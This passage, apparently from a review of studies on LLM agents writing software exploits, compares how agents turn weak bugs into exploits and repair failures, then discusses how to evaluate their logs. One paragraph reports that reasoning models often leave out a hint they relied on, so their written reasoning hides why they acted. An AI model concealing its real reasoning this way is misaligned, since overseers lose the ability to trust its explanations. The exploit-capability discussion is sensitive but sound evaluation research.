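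Successful agents also found stronger uses for weak bugs. All three agents produced the same type of crash in the Apache Arrow task. Claude Code concluded that the bug only allowed it to read memory, and Kimi found nothing useful to overwrite. Codex changed its input so that the same bug produced a limited overwrite, tracked what the program later did with the corrupted memory, and used that to build the rest of the exploit. In GnuPG, an encryption program, Claude Code likewise turned a bug that first appeared to allow only a read into a controllable write. Claude Code did better than Codex on two image-processing tasks, where it captured the flag and Codex stopped at a crash.

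*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a simpler example of the difference between revising an approach and retrying blindly. Agents had to write an image file that triggers a bug in GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, and many of their files began with the wrong identifying byte. One agent noticed the mistake when it examined its own output at its 28th file. Another kept generating files with the same fault. Of 36 runs, the 13 that never produced the correct first byte all failed, and eight more failed even though they got it right.

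Noticing a mistake and repairing it appear to be separate skills. *POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran four models on 55 pwn challenges in the same scaffold, so that differences between the runs came from the models. The models were much better at working out where an exploit had failed than at writing a correct repair, and their edits frequently made no progress or broke something that had already worked. A model can therefore diagnose its failures well over many revisions and still not produce a working exploit.

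### How far to trust the logs

The labels in these studies depend on human or machine judgment. Fujiwara and colleagues' two evaluators worked independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the poster gives no disagreement rate. Wijayadi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 label how the patch had influenced each successful run, including the 20 of 26 that GPT-5.6 had produced.

Lu and colleagues first labelled runs with fixed rules, then used a language model to check the labels. They found that many steps marked as reading code were actually testing an idea about a bug. Correcting these labels raised the share of tokens spent on reasoning about triggers from 4.8% to 17.3%. In a blind check, human labels matched the corrected ones 94% of the time. The combined share for reading code and reasoning about triggers hardly changed, so it is more reliable than either share alone. Only one author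 assigned the causes of failure.

The samples are also small or selected. Wijayadi and colleagues chose their run comparisons because one agent had succeeded, and they caution that the cases don't show how common a behaviour is or whether it caused the success. Failed runs may contain just as many sensible changes of plan.

A model's written reasoning may not show why it acted. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models that had used a hint to reach an answer mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. Even if a log contains a clear argument for abandoning a bug, the agent may have abandoned it for another reason.

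But an agent's written reasoning does sometimes affect its actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested models in a file-moving task where some files were locked. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning written for a version in which the file was unlocked, one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and another in 41 of 104. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the action in only one case, so the effect didn't depend on the most obvious statements. Both models were far smaller than those that write exploits. An agent's commands are safer evidence than its explanations, because they show when it switches from one part of a program to another, whatever it wrote about the switch.

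### Records that would separate planning from trial and error

A better study would grade every stage of every run, including the repairs. Zhang and colleagues' POMA comes closest for pwn. It divides a run into eight positions. Six follow the exploit from understanding the bug to the final effect, and two cover diagnosing failures and keeping earlier results intact while editing. An address or other intermediate result counts as valid only when the target program's behaviour confirms it, and it becomes stale when a newer version replaces it. POMA also measures how often revisions undo earlier progress:

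Regression rate = revisions that broke a confirmed result and did not restore it / all revisions that can be compared

If an agent revised its exploit ten times and three revisions did lasting damage, its regression rate would be 30%. A high rate would suggest that later revisions were undoing earlier progress.

On a set of easier reverse-engineering challenges, however, Benkraouda and colleagues found that failed runs reached nearly every analysis stage more often than successful ones, because many of those challenges can be solved without analysing the whole program. The grader would therefore need to distinguish a useful shortcut from a missing step such as Codex's address leak.

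The evaluator should also record each change of plan, including the approach the agent dropped, the outputs it had seen by then and the approach it chose next. Labellers should not know whether the run succeeded, since they might label a switch "insight" in a successful run and "wandering" in a failed one. Running each task several times would show whether an agent usually makes the same switch or made it once by luck.

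Even this record would only show that the agent switched routes after seeing a piece of evidence. To test whether the evidence caused the switch, the evaluator could save the agent's history and files from just before it, then replay the run from that point many times. Half the replays would include the debugger output that appeared to refute the old route, and the other half would replace it with an uninformative one. If the agent changes route in most replays with the original output and few with the replacement, it was revising its plan in response to evidence. If it changes route equally often in both, the original switch was closer to another guess.
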